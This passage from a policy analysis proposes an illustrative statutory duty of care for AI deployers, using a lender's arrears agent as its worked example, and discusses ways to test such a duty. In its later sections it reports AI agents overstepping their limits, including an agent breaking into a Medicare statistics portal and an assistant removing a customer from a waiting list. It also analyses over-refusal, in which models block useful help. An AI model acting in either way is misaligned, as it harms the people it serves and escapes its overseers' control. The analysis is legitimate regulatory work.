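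It might also cover the borrower's landlord, whose rent goes unpaid. Including the landlord does little harm when a regulator is trying to prevent bad plans, since preventing them helps the landlord too. Coverage that wide would be much too broad for compensation, which the draft limits to direct harm.

### Which harms count

The draft lists the kinds of harm that deployers must prevent. If it referred only to "harm", courts would have to decide whether embarrassment counts. The narrower word "injury" would not cover debt.

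| Harm | Too narrow | Too broad | In the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical** | "Serious injury" misses a chest infection caught in an unheated flat | "Any effect on health" catches one poor night's sleep | "Injury or illness" |
| **Financial** | "Serious financial loss" misses a £60 error on 200 accounts | "Any financial loss" catches a charge of a few pence | "Financial loss that is more than trivial for the person who suffers it" |
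| **Psychological** | "Psychiatric illness" misses a customer too frightened to open letters | "Distress" catches most honest letters about debt | "Serious psychological harm" |
| **Discriminatory** | "Deliberate discrimination" misses bias that nobody intended | "Unfair treatment" catches anyone who got a worse deal | "Unlawful discrimination" |
| **Collective** | "Harm to an individual" misses a shared fault that overwhelms debt advisers | "Harm to society" leaves each lender guessing | A power for the regulator to collect data |

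Colorado's new law shows how a definition can miss the main problem. Customers can ask for a human review after an "adverse outcome", such as a refusal or materially worse terms than similar customers get. But if an AI agent signs a customer up to a plan they can't afford, that may not count as an adverse outcome.

Collective harm doesn't fit a duty on individual deployers, because no lender can see how many others use the same model. Reed and colleagues doubt that regulators have the expertise to find system-wide risks in firms' reports. They suggest that the law might require major AI providers to do the analysis, since their staff are most likely to have the skills. But providers would then be reporting on the dangers of their own products, so regulators would still need enough expertise to check the work.

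### Risk or actual harm

If the duty said only that a deployer "must not cause harm", a regulator would have to wait for the first unaffordable plan before acting. Changing the wording to "must not expose anyone to a real risk of harm" would let the regulator act against an untested agent before launch. The word "real" matters because every AI system carries some risk.

An alternative is to require good systems. *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia*, an Australian Government paper from May 2026 that preceded the country's bill, proposed that an online service would breach its duty if it failed to take reasonable steps to maintain "effective systems and processes". A single piece of harmful content would not be a breach, but frequent harmful content could be evidence of one.

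That suits a platform with millions of user posts, but it would excuse the lender too easily. If a customer says they are skipping meals and the agent proposes a higher payment, the customer deserves redress even if the lender's systems are generally good. The draft therefore treats exposing people to risk as the breach and deals with compensation for individual harm separately.

### How much the deployer must do

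In the earlier example, trained staff for acutely distressed customers would cost £600,000 a year and prevent £360,000 of harm. The choice of standard determines whether the lender has to provide them:

- **"Must ensure that nobody suffers harm."** The lender is liable for all the bad plans, including any that nobody could have prevented. But if it only has to pay compensation, £360,000 is cheaper than the staff, so it may pay up and leave the fault in place.
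- **"Must take reasonable steps to prevent harm."** The lender can argue that a reasonable firm doesn't spend £600,000 to prevent £360,000 of harm.
- **"Must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that nobody faces a real risk of harm."** The lender must provide the staff, unless a court thinks that 1.7 times the benefit is grossly disproportionate.

A guarantee could also deter useful AI. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan considers a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm themselves, it may make the model "clam up" far more often than is good for the public, because it bears all the cost of the harm but receives only part of the benefit of useful answers.

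Defenders of strict liability reply that the government could subsidise useful AI. Ramakrishnan answers that even a heavily subsidised developer would gain by blocking any answer that might lead to a claim. Only a subsidy aimed at particular answers would fix that, and it would be very hard to run. The argument concerns developers under American law and applies less strongly to a lender, which has far fewer uses to foresee. But a lender that had to guarantee every repayment plan would still refuse many good ones.

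A duty to take reasonably practicable steps can also favour AI. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that once a tool outperforms people at a reasonable cost, such a duty requires firms to use it. It cites Australian enforcement against the bank Westpac and the casino company Crown for lacking adequate automated systems. However, the duty has this effect only if it covers the whole activity. A duty limited to "the use of AI" would penalise a lender for its AI agent's mistakes but not for keeping staff who make twice as many, so a cautious lender might avoid AI even where it was safer.

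Colorado dropped "reasonable care". The law firm ArentFox Schiff attributes the repeal to criticism that the original duties would stifle innovation. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) says it removed "vague standards". The privacy group EPIC counts the duty of care among many important protections that consumers lost. The complaint about vagueness is fair, but codes and worked examples can address it while the duty stays in place.

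### When a safeguard denies people help

Suppose 4,000 customers a year ask the arrears agent which bills to pay first. In 80 cases it gives dangerous advice, such as paying the loan before the rent, and the customer loses £1,500 on average. The other 3,920 customers get useful answers, and a quarter of them would each lose £200 without that advice.

The lender could stop the agent from answering such questions at all, or it could act only when a customer mentions rent arrears or eviction. Customers mention these in 400 of the conversations, including 60 of the 80 dangerous ones. In those cases, the lender could block the answer or pass the customer to staff, which costs £60 each time.

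| Safeguard | Harm prevented | Harm from lost help | Cost to the lender | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Block every answer** | £120,000 | £196,000 | None | −£76,000 |
| **Block answers about rent arrears and eviction** | £90,000 | £17,000 | None | £73,000 |
| **Pass those customers to staff** | £90,000 | None | £24,000 | £66,000 |

Blocking every answer would prevent all dangerous advice but do more harm than good. A duty that counted only harm from what the agent says would still reward deployers for blocking everything, so the draft also counts harm from refused or delayed help.

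The narrower block has the highest net benefit, but it leaves 85 customers harmed by a problem the lender created. Under the draft, the lender would have to use staff, because spending £24,000 to prevent £90,000 of harm is clearly proportionate.

Comparisons are harder when the harms differ in kind. HSE's value for preventing one death, £2,264,000, equals a loss of £200 for 11,320 people. Many people would reject treating those harms as equal, but a rule that any risk of death outweighs any financial loss would require an agent to refuse almost every question about medicine. The draft leaves the harms unranked and requires the deployer to record the harm on each side, and who would suffer it, before choosing a safeguard. A regulator can then see whether the deployer overlooked a better option, such as using staff.

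The objection about free speech is strongest here. The drafter could exempt "lawful information", but that would protect an agent that gave accurate details of suicide methods to a customer in despair. Without any protection for speech, a library's chatbot might refuse to give the same facts to a researcher. The Australian paper combined a threshold of "serious harm" with an expectation that services have regard to freedom of expression. The draft strikes a similar balance by requiring the deployer to weigh access to lawful information. This leaves uncertainty for services that mainly publish or discuss ideas, and a legislature might reasonably exclude journalism altogether. An arrears agent raises much less difficulty because a lender has no good reason to let it argue about politics.

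### Why the cost test doesn't suit discrimination

American courts often test for negligence with a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* is the probability of harm and *L* is the size of the loss. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, points out that *B* is hard to define for AI. If a hospital buys a tool because it detects patterns invisible to doctors, no amount of effort may let a doctor check its answers. Htin would measure *B* by the cost of following recognised safety processes, and would improve estimates of *P* by requiring firms to report serious failures and near misses to a central database.

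Better data would help in valuing physical and financial harm, but it would not settle what price to put on being treated worse because of one's race. Suppose the agent misunderstands 200 customers who write English as a second language and gives them worse plans, which cost them £50 each. The harm is £10,000, so with a disproportion factor of three, the lender could refuse a fix that costs £60,000. If the same fault affected 5,000 customers, the harm would be £250,000 and the lender would have to act. The cost test therefore gives the least protection to the smallest minorities, who may need it most.

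Putting a price on the insult doesn't solve the problem. The lender could still refuse the fix if the price were £49 per person and would have to pay for it at £51, but nobody could defend either figure.

Discrimination law already treats cost differently. Under the Equality Act 2010, a business can't justify treating someone worse because of their race, however much it saves. It can justify a neutral practice that disadvantages one group if the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, but courts have held that saving money alone can't justify it.

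The draft leaves discrimination to its existing tests rather than applying the cost test to every harm or adopting Colorado's former duty of "reasonable care" against discrimination. This also avoids creating a second, conflicting law of discrimination. The draft borrows one useful provision from Colorado's 2024 Act, under which testing a system for bias did not itself count as discrimination.

Other affronts to dignity, such as when an agent mocks a customer or reveals their debts to a relative, are also difficult to assign a monetary value. A duty to "treat people with dignity" would cover them but give deployers little guidance. A regulator could more usefully identify the acts that recur and ban them specifically.

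### What suppliers must disclose

A law that only required suppliers to answer deployers' questions would help a bank that knew what to ask, but not a small lender that didn't. Colorado's 2024 Act went further, requiring developers to provide the information deployers needed to comply, including a system's known limitations and how it had been tested. But it gave developers up to 90 days to report newly discovered discrimination, during which the arrears agent would hold about 49,000 conversations.

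The 2026 law requires developers to notify deployers of important updates within "a reasonable time", which could mean after the update. It exempts a company whose component is used in a decision-making system without its knowledge, which could include the model company in the arrears example. The draft requires notice before an update and immediate warning of a serious risk, and it applies to the model company with respect to what that company knows about its own model.

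Neither Colorado law requires developers to reveal trade secrets, but under the 2026 law a developer must tell the deployer when it withholds information. The draft copies this notice requirement because a lender that knows a test result is missing can buy from another developer.

Suppliers may also use contracts to pass the risk back to the lender. Colorado's new law voids clauses that protect a company from the consequences of its own discrimination, and according to the law firm Taft, the law divides fault for unlawful discrimination by relative responsibility. The draft extends the ban on such clauses to all the harms it covers.

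### Records and guidance

A duty to keep "adequate records" would let a careful small firm use a simple log, but it would also let careless firms keep almost nothing. A duty to complete "a full assessment every year" is easy to check, but if the assessment was due in December, an update in March would go unassessed until then. Colorado's 2024 Act required assessments annually and within 90 days after a major modification. The draft requires one before the deployer accepts the change.

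Colorado's new law requires deployers to keep records for three years after a decision. For a two-year repayment plan, that leaves only a year after the last payment, so the draft starts the retention period when the plan ends.

A serious objection is that the duty overlaps with existing law. Reed and colleagues note that a bank in the EU that scores borrowers with AI must satisfy data protection law, the AI Act, consumer credit rules and equality law, among others, and that these set incompatible tests for the same system. One monitoring report can also expose the bank to action under several of them. The draft can't remove that conflict, but it lets deployers use an assessment made for another law so far as it covers the same risk, as Colorado did in 2024. It also prevents two regulators from fining a deployer for the same failure.

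The drafter must also decide how much legal weight to give guidance. If deployers need only "have regard to" a code, they can read it and ignore it. If following the code is a complete defence, they have little reason to look for dangers it leaves out, as happened before the Grenfell fire. Htin proposes a middle option, in which following any widely recognised standard would be initial evidence of reasonable care. That is too generous where the standard mostly covers management procedures, since a lender could follow it perfectly while its agent kept failing distressed customers. The draft uses the 1974 Act's rule for deployers that depart from a code, and treats following a code as evidence in the deployer's favour unless the deployer should have known that the code wasn't working.

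Reed and colleagues worry that regulators don't know enough about AI to write such codes, and think regulators may have to rely on firms to devise their own precautions. This supports a general duty, but the regulator still has to judge the results. Like the Australian proposal, the draft lets the regulator order an independent audit at the company's expense if it has a reasonable basis to suspect a systemic failure.

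### Proof and enforcement

The draft divides the burden of proof between the regulator and the deployer, as section 40 of the 1974 Act does between prosecutor and accused. A lender could benefit from having kept no evidence if the regulator had to prove everything, while a deployer that had to prove its system was safe could lose without anyone showing a danger. The draft's penalties are civil, though, so no one risks prison.

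This leaves the lender exposed if only the supplier has the evidence. Htin would presume a developer negligent when its system caused unexplained harm, unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised process. Ramakrishnan would go less far, letting an American jury hear the victim's claim without further evidence of carelessness if a model's behaviour closely resembled a crime or deliberate wrong, or clearly fell short of legitimate safety expectations. The draft instead requires the supplier to produce the evidence and allows it to be fined if it refuses. The lender can't be fined for failing to prove something only the supplier knows, but it must still compensate customers and fix or stop the agent.

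Enforcement by a regulator alone, as in Colorado, gives deployers consistency but leaves victims with nothing if the regulator is too busy to act. A right to sue helps mainly people with large losses, and the threat of lawsuits may make deployers refuse to provide useful services. The draft combines a regulator with an ombudsman that people can use for free. For compensation, it treats the agent's conduct as the deployer's own, as if the agent were an employee.

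### One duty for the whole economy, or one for each sector

The main argument for sector-specific duties is that existing regulators already know their sectors. The FCA understands arrears and HSE understands forklifts, whereas a new AI regulator would have to learn about both. Reed and colleagues warn that a requirement suited to credit scoring may be entirely wrong for moderating online content. Colorado's economy-wide law already makes special arrangements for health care, insurance, credit, education and medical devices, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Existing sector duties also cover mistakes by both staff and software, so they don't discourage firms from using AI that is safer than people.

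But sector duties leave gaps. If a letting agent used the same software to chase tenants for rent, the Consumer Duty would not normally apply. Suppliers also sell to several sectors and would face different disclosure rules in each.

The best compromise is probably a short common duty that existing regulators enforce in their own sectors, with a default regulator for deployers in other sectors. Where a sector already has an equally protective duty, as consumer finance does, that duty should apply instead, with only the supplier clause added. The government could start in sectors with a capable regulator and measurable harm. The default regulator would be the weak point because it would have the widest range of deployers to oversee and the least experience.

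### The illustrative duty

1. **Duty.** A deployer must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its use of an AI system does not expose any individual to a real risk of harm.
2. **Deployer.** A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its activities or offers one to others under its own authority.
3. **Harm.** Harm means injury, illness, serious psychological harm, or financial loss that is more than trivial for the person who suffers it. It includes harm from refusing or delaying help.
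4. **Discrimination.** A deployer must not use an AI system to discriminate unlawfully. Discrimination law decides whether cost is relevant. Testing for bias is not itself discrimination.
5. **Choosing safeguards.** A deployer must consider the harm a safeguard may cause, its effect on different groups, and people's access to lawful information.
6. **Suppliers.** Anyone who supplies an AI system, or a model within it, must give deployers the safety information they need, say what it has withheld, give notice before any important update, and warn of serious risks at once. No contract can remove these duties or shift liability for breaching them.
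7. **Records.** A deployer must assess the risks before first use and before each important change, monitor results, and keep the records for three years after the system's decisions stop having effect. Assessments under other laws count where they cover the same risk. Regulations may reduce this work for low-risk uses.
8. **Codes.** A deployer that departs from an approved code must show that it complied another way. Following the code is evidence of compliance, unless the deployer should have known that it was not preventing harm.
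9. **Proof.** The regulator must prove a real risk of harm. The deployer must then prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Suppliers must produce relevant evidence, and a deployer is not liable to a fine for lacking evidence that a supplier withheld.
10. **Enforcement.** The sector's regulator, or the default regulator, may collect data on shared models, order an audit, stop a system's use and impose civil penalties. No deployer pays two penalties for the same failure. An ombudsman may award compensation for direct harm, treating the system's conduct as the deployer's own.

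If this duty applied to the arrears lender, it would have to:

- ask the supplier for its test results and a list of anything it has withheld
- test the agent before launch on customers who mistype their income or are in acute distress
- check the income each customer gives against its own records
- pass acutely distressed customers to trained staff, and measure how often the agent fails to recognise them
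- have its loan system reject large plans until a member of staff has approved them, and ask that person to work out an affordable payment before seeing the agent's figure
- count the good plans the agent refuses as well as the bad ones it accepts
- compare results between groups of customers, and read a random sample of conversations
- test each update before accepting it, and keep enough staff to take over if it has to switch the agent off
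- find and compensate customers whom the agent has harmed, including those who never complained

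## Testing a draft duty before and after it becomes law

A legislature can try out a draft like the illustrative duty before enacting it, and measure its effects afterwards. Four questions need separate tests:

- **Agreement:** do people who apply the duty independently reach the same verdict on the same facts?
- **Coverage:** does the duty catch the right cases and leave the others alone?
- **Workability:** can firms do what it asks?
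- **Effect:** does it reduce harm?

A draft duty can pass one test and fail another. For example, inspectors might all agree that a harmless invoicing tool breaches a badly worded duty, or lenders might keep perfect records while their customers get plans they can't afford.

### Do assessors agree?

Suppose a government recruits 20 inspectors, 20 lawyers and 20 compliance managers. Working alone, each reads the same 60 written cases and decides whether the AI system exposed somebody to a real risk of harm and, if so, whether it was reasonably practicable for the deployer to do more. If the assessors agree about the risk but disagree about what was practicable, the "reasonably practicable" test needs better guidance and the definition of harm can stay as it is.

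Some cases should come in pairs that differ by one fact. In one version, trained staff for distressed customers cost 1.7 times the harm they would prevent, and in the other they cost ten times as much. Assessors who give the same verdict on both are probably ignoring the cost. A random half of each group of assessors could also receive a draft code of practice, to test whether it makes verdicts more consistent.

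The percentage of cases on which two people agree can be misleading, because two assessors who find a breach almost every time will mostly agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two assessors always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. The table shows two pairs of assessors who each judge 100 cases.

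| | Each finds a breach in 50 cases | Each finds a breach in 90 cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Both find a breach** | 40 | 80 |
| **Only one finds a breach** | 20 | 20 |
| **Neither finds a breach** | 40 | 0 |
| **Observed agreement** | 80% | 80% |
| **Chance agreement** | 50% | 82% |
| **Kappa** | 0.6 | −0.11 |

For the second pair, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about −0.11. Each assessor clears ten deployers, but they clear none in common, so whether a deployer is cleared depends on who judges it. A trial therefore needs a mix of breaches and non-breaches. Its results should also include how often each group finds a breach, because kappa doesn't show which group is stricter. With 60 cases, a kappa of 0.6 for one pair has a margin of error of about 0.2.

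Existing studies of consistency mostly concern more concrete questions. In *Machine safety evaluation in small metal working facilities*, three raters assessed 59 machines in four workshops, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.57 to 0.84, which the researchers considered good to very good. But the raters mainly checked whether guards, safety devices and suitable programmes were present, which is much easier to judge than whether an employer could reasonably have done more. Yamin, Parker and colleagues (2017), in *Self-audit of lockout/tagout in manufacturing workplaces*, noted that few safety audit tools had been tested for either agreement or accuracy.

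More detailed rules don't always produce more agreement among inspectors. In *The Politics of Legalism* (1995), John and Valerie Braithwaite argued that Australian nursing-home inspectors, who applied 31 broad standards, were more consistent than American inspectors with hundreds of specific rules. The Americans had too many rules to check them all, so different inspectors concentrated on different ones. That is encouraging for a general duty, but it may not apply as well to AI deployers, because an inspector can't watch 200,000 conversations the way they can watch staff treat a resident.

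The trial should include firms because they have to apply the duty long before an inspector arrives. Bejan, Parker and colleagues used a similar design in *A comparison of owner and expert evaluation of health and safety*, comparing evaluations by owners of small car repair shops with those of experts.

### Judging past incidents without hindsight

Assessors can test the draft's coverage by applying it to past incidents. They should see only what the deployer knew or could have found out before the harm, preferably with the names disguised. They also need cases in which a deployer took similar risks and no harm followed, so that they don't come to assume every case ended in harm.

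Jake Moffatt, a bereaved passenger, used Air Canada's chatbot while booking a flight in November 2022, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could claim a bereavement discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out claims after travel, as the law firm Lerners points out. Moffatt didn't open the page, and the tribunal later awarded him C$650.88 in damages (CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*).

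The illustrative duty covers this case because the loss was more than trivial and the airline could have found the contradiction by asking its chatbot common questions about fares and comparing the answers with its published policy. Mondaq's *AI conversations* recounts that in February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline would update it. Assessors must ignore that admission when judging what the airline should have done in November, but it would count heavily if the chatbot had misled another passenger in March.

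The Australian government's **Robodebt** scheme compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and demanded money back. The law required income to be assessed fortnight by fortnight, but the scheme averaged it over longer periods. Suppose somebody earned nothing for 13 fortnights while on benefits, then earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the rest of the year. Their average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so they appear to have hidden A$13,000 of income while claiming. SBS News reports that the scheme recovered more than A$750 million from nearly 400,000 people.

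Anyone could have found this flaw with pencil and paper, and officials did. In November 2014 an official at the Department of Social Services called the method "flawed" because the law required fortnightly assessment, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The deployer here is the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, so assessors need to know what warnings reached it. Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports no evidence that Social Services passed on its November legal advice at the time. But in January 2015 a Social Services manager told Human Services by email that his department did not support the proposal. Assessors can count that email, but not the Royal Commission's later description of averaging as "patently unreliable", which appears in the preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report*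 (2023).

On these facts the breach is clear. The department could have asked people for payslips, and it couldn't count the money it would have given up as a cost, because it had no right to collect debts that didn't exist. Yet the illustrative duty might not apply, because it never defines "AI system" and averaging is simple arithmetic. The EU AI Act's definition depends on a system's ability to infer how to produce its output, so a draft that copied it would probably exclude the incident that harmed the most people. The New South Wales definition, which includes algorithms and automation, would cover it. The same argument could arise over a simple version of the Dutch tax authority's risk scores. A duty that covers automated systems generally would be better.

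The draft also doesn't say whether it binds the government. The general duties in the 1974 Act bind it, but HSE can't prosecute the Crown for breaching them. Fining a department mostly moves public money around, so a power to stop the department's AI system would matter more.

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the safeguards usual in the company's public models. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026, reporting from documents tabled in parliament). The agent retrieved public and non-public files. The prime minister said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

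This kind of failure was foreseeable, even though nobody could have predicted that an agent would attack this particular portal. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), written with four allied countries' cyber security agencies, had warned in May that agents "may pursue their objectives in ways developers did not anticipate" and that organisations should never give them broad or unrestricted access. OpenAI could have limited which outside systems the agent could reach, or had it practise on copies of them.

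Other evidence is harder to date. Researchers have documented OpenAI agents altering a German coding wiki from mid-May, and OpenAI later said it had seen "early signs" of unintended internet use before a separate incident in July (Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Neither fact shows what the company knew by 19 June, so an assessor should leave both out unless OpenAI's internal records show when it learned of the activity.

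The illustrative duty handles this case badly. OpenAI was using an AI system in its activities, so it was probably a deployer, though it could argue that training is development. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) describes the breach as part of a training exercise and reports that the government had yet to determine who was legally responsible. The list of harms is a bigger obstacle, because a break-in that yields only statistics may cause none of them. A regulator could argue that the same agent might have reached patients' records next, but adding unauthorised access to computer systems to the list would be safer.

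A second gap in the draft is that it would not have required OpenAI to email Services Australia about the incident. The draft makes suppliers warn deployers, but the agency was neither OpenAI's customer nor its supplier. OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August and emailed the agency on 10 September.

In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on an AI assistant that booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the change. Losing a chance at a gym class does almost no harm, so the right verdict under the draft duty is no breach. Assessors who find a breach are probably punishing the assistant's odd behaviour rather than the risk it created. A paired case could move the same assistant to a hospital's waiting list, where the duty ought to apply.

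One such case can't show that overreach is rare. Even if assessors cleared ten out of ten harmless cases, the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate would be about 26%.

### Can firms carry it out?

Policy prototyping means asking firms to try a draft rule on their own products before lawmakers finalise it. Meta, which develops AI models, supports a policy prototyping programme called Open Loop. *Introducing Open Loop, a global program bridging tech and policy innovation*, which the company published when it was still called Facebook, describes four steps. A group of companies, officials and academics writes a trial rule. Firms apply it to their products and report how clear, applicable and effective they find it. The group then revises the rule and makes recommendations to policymakers.

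Open Loop's largest trial tested the EU AI Act while it was still a proposal. Open Loop's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) covers the first part, which ran in June and July 2022 in partnership with Estonian ministries. The whole programme involved more than 60 participants from over 50 companies. According to Meta's *Testing the EU’s AI Act’s Effectiveness With the Open Loop Initiative* (2023), it led to six recommendations, including a clearer division of responsibility between companies in the supply chain, more guidance on risk assessment, and more realistic standards for data quality. The question of how to divide responsibility also contributed to the failure of Colorado's duty.

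An American trial with 40 companies, run from January to April 2024, covered AI-generated content and attempts to make models misbehave. One of its recommendations was that requirements should be flexible enough for companies to decide according to context (Open Loop). A British trial came closer to testing a general duty, because firms tried out the competition regulator's broad principles for AI.

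Meta has an obvious interest in the results because it would be subject to many of the rules its programme tests. Open Loop material also includes a call for Europe to give up what it describes as a "zero-risk" enforcement model. The firms' complaints can still be valid. If 50 companies can't tell whether they are developers or deployers, the draft has a problem regardless of who paid for the survey. The funding matters more because the trials don't survey the firms' customers. Firms know what a rule costs them, but they are poorly placed to judge whether it protects those customers.

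A government could run a more demanding trial by giving 40 lenders of different sizes the illustrative duty and the same arrears agent, in which the organisers have hidden ten faults. One fault would make the agent treat a monthly wage as a weekly one, and another would make it miss customers who mention skipping meals. Each lender would have six weeks to assess the risks, question the supplier and choose safeguards, and would record the hours it spent. Independent assessors would then count the faults each lender found and check whether its safeguards worked.

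If large banks find eight of the ten and small lenders find three, the duty works mainly for banks, even if everyone says it is clear. The government could learn how much the supplier clause helps by repeating the trial with a supplier that must disclose its test results. The FCA's AI Live Testing includes real customers, but the firms in it volunteered, so this trial should recruit some lenders at random and pay them for their time.

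### Does it reduce harm?

If the duty applies to every deployer on the same day, nobody can separate its effect from that of a better model or a fall in interest rates. A staged introduction avoids this by having some deployers, chosen at random, start earlier than others. California's regulator chose workplaces to inspect in much the same way.

Suppose unaffordable plans fall from 11 to 7 per 1,000 conversations among lenders that start under the duty first, and from 11 to 9 among those still waiting. About half of the first group's reduction of 4 per 1,000 would probably have happened without the duty, so the duty's estimated effect is a reduction of 2 per 1,000.

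Lenders that share a supplier have to come under the duty at the same time. Otherwise, when one lender makes the supplier fix the agent, lenders in the waiting group get the same fix and the duty appears to have no effect. If 240 lenders use 24 suppliers, the draw is between 24 groups, so the result is much less precise than if each lender were drawn separately.

The evaluators would also have to read about 16,000 conversations from lenders under the duty and 16,000 from the rest to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 11 to 8 per 1,000, at the usual 5% significance threshold. At five minutes each, that is roughly 2,700 hours of reading. They would need still more conversations because those with the same agent tend to go wrong in the same way. A country with only a few dozen deployers in a sector could probably detect only a large effect.

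The government should publish its measures before the first group starts. If the duty has no effect and evaluators test 20 independent measures at the 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to show an effect. For arrears, the main measure could be the share of plans in a random sample that are unaffordable, as judged by people who don't know which lenders the duty covers. The evaluators should also track refusals of good plans, compliance costs and results for distressed customers.

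The main objection to phasing in the duty by group is that customers in the last group wait longer for protection. That is a real drawback, but legislatures already phase in laws for administrative reasons and learn nothing from the delay. The regulator could keep its power to stop a dangerous agent in any group from the first day. This would make the comparison between groups slightly less informative, but the added protection would justify it.

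### Why reported incidents may rise

A successful duty may increase the number of reported incidents at first, because firms start looking for harm and telling the regulator about it. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents a year before the duty starts and firms report 20% of them. Afterwards there are 700 a year and firms report 50%. Reports rise from 200 to 350, although incidents have fallen by 30%.

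In Australia, organisations reported 893 data breaches in 2023 and 1,113 in 2024, according to the Australian National Audit Office. These totals don't show whether attackers became more successful, organisations became better at noticing and reporting breaches, or both.

Evaluators can estimate the share of incidents that firms report by taking a random sample of conversations, finding the incidents themselves, and checking how many the firms had already reported. If the firms had reported 10 of 50 incidents before the duty and 25 of 50 afterwards, the reporting rate rose from 20% to 50%. Dividing official totals of 200 and 350 by these rates gives an estimated 1,000 incidents before the duty and 700 afterwards. Fifty incidents is a small sample, so both estimates would be rough, but they would at least show the direction of the change.

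### Australia's impact analysis

The Australian government published an impact analysis for its digital duty of care on 8 September 2026, the day it released the draft bill. The responsible department used an earlier review of the Online Safety Act rather than preparing a new analysis, and certified in a letter that the review was equivalent (Office of Impact Analysis, *Certification as Impact Analysis Equivalent*, 2026). The Office checked whether the review was relevant and covered seven standard questions, but it does not assess the quality of documents used in this way.

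The published assessment estimates that the draft duty would cost Australian businesses an average of A$1.408 million a year over ten years, which is surprisingly little. If 2,000 businesses had to act, each would spend about A$700 a year, perhaps enough for a couple of hours of a lawyer's time. Yet Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* says the draft covers almost the whole digital ecosystem, including ordinary websites and apps, and predicts that the minister's power to exempt low-risk services will "do a lot of heavy lifting". Either the exemptions will remove nearly everyone or the estimate is too low. The estimate may also leave out much of what the largest platforms will spend, because they are foreign.

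The assessment describes the benefits only in words, such as a "substantial uplift in online safety". It doesn't estimate how many children the duty would protect, or from what. It acknowledges that small services may think they have to do more than the law requires, and that services may moderate content more strictly than intended. For both problems it mainly proposes guidance, and it doesn't estimate how much lawful material people might lose. It also says changes to the complaints system may increase the regulator's workload at first, which is another reason not to judge the law by early complaint totals.

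Parliament toughened the bill before passing it, so the September estimate doesn't describe the final law. Britain did somewhat better with its Online Safety Act. In 2022 the independent Regulatory Policy Committee scored the government's analysis, rating the plans for monitoring and evaluation "good" and the cost-benefit analysis "satisfactory". The committee's *Online Safety Act 2023 RPC opinion* (2024) reviews a version updated for Parliament's changes.

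Australia probably still has time to collect a baseline before the main duty starts. The eSafety Commissioner could survey children now about the harm they encounter, including on chatbots, and repeat the same questions each year. Children in New Zealand use many of the same services without being covered by the Australian law, so they would make a rough comparison group. If a platform changes its design in both countries, the comparison will understate the law's effect.
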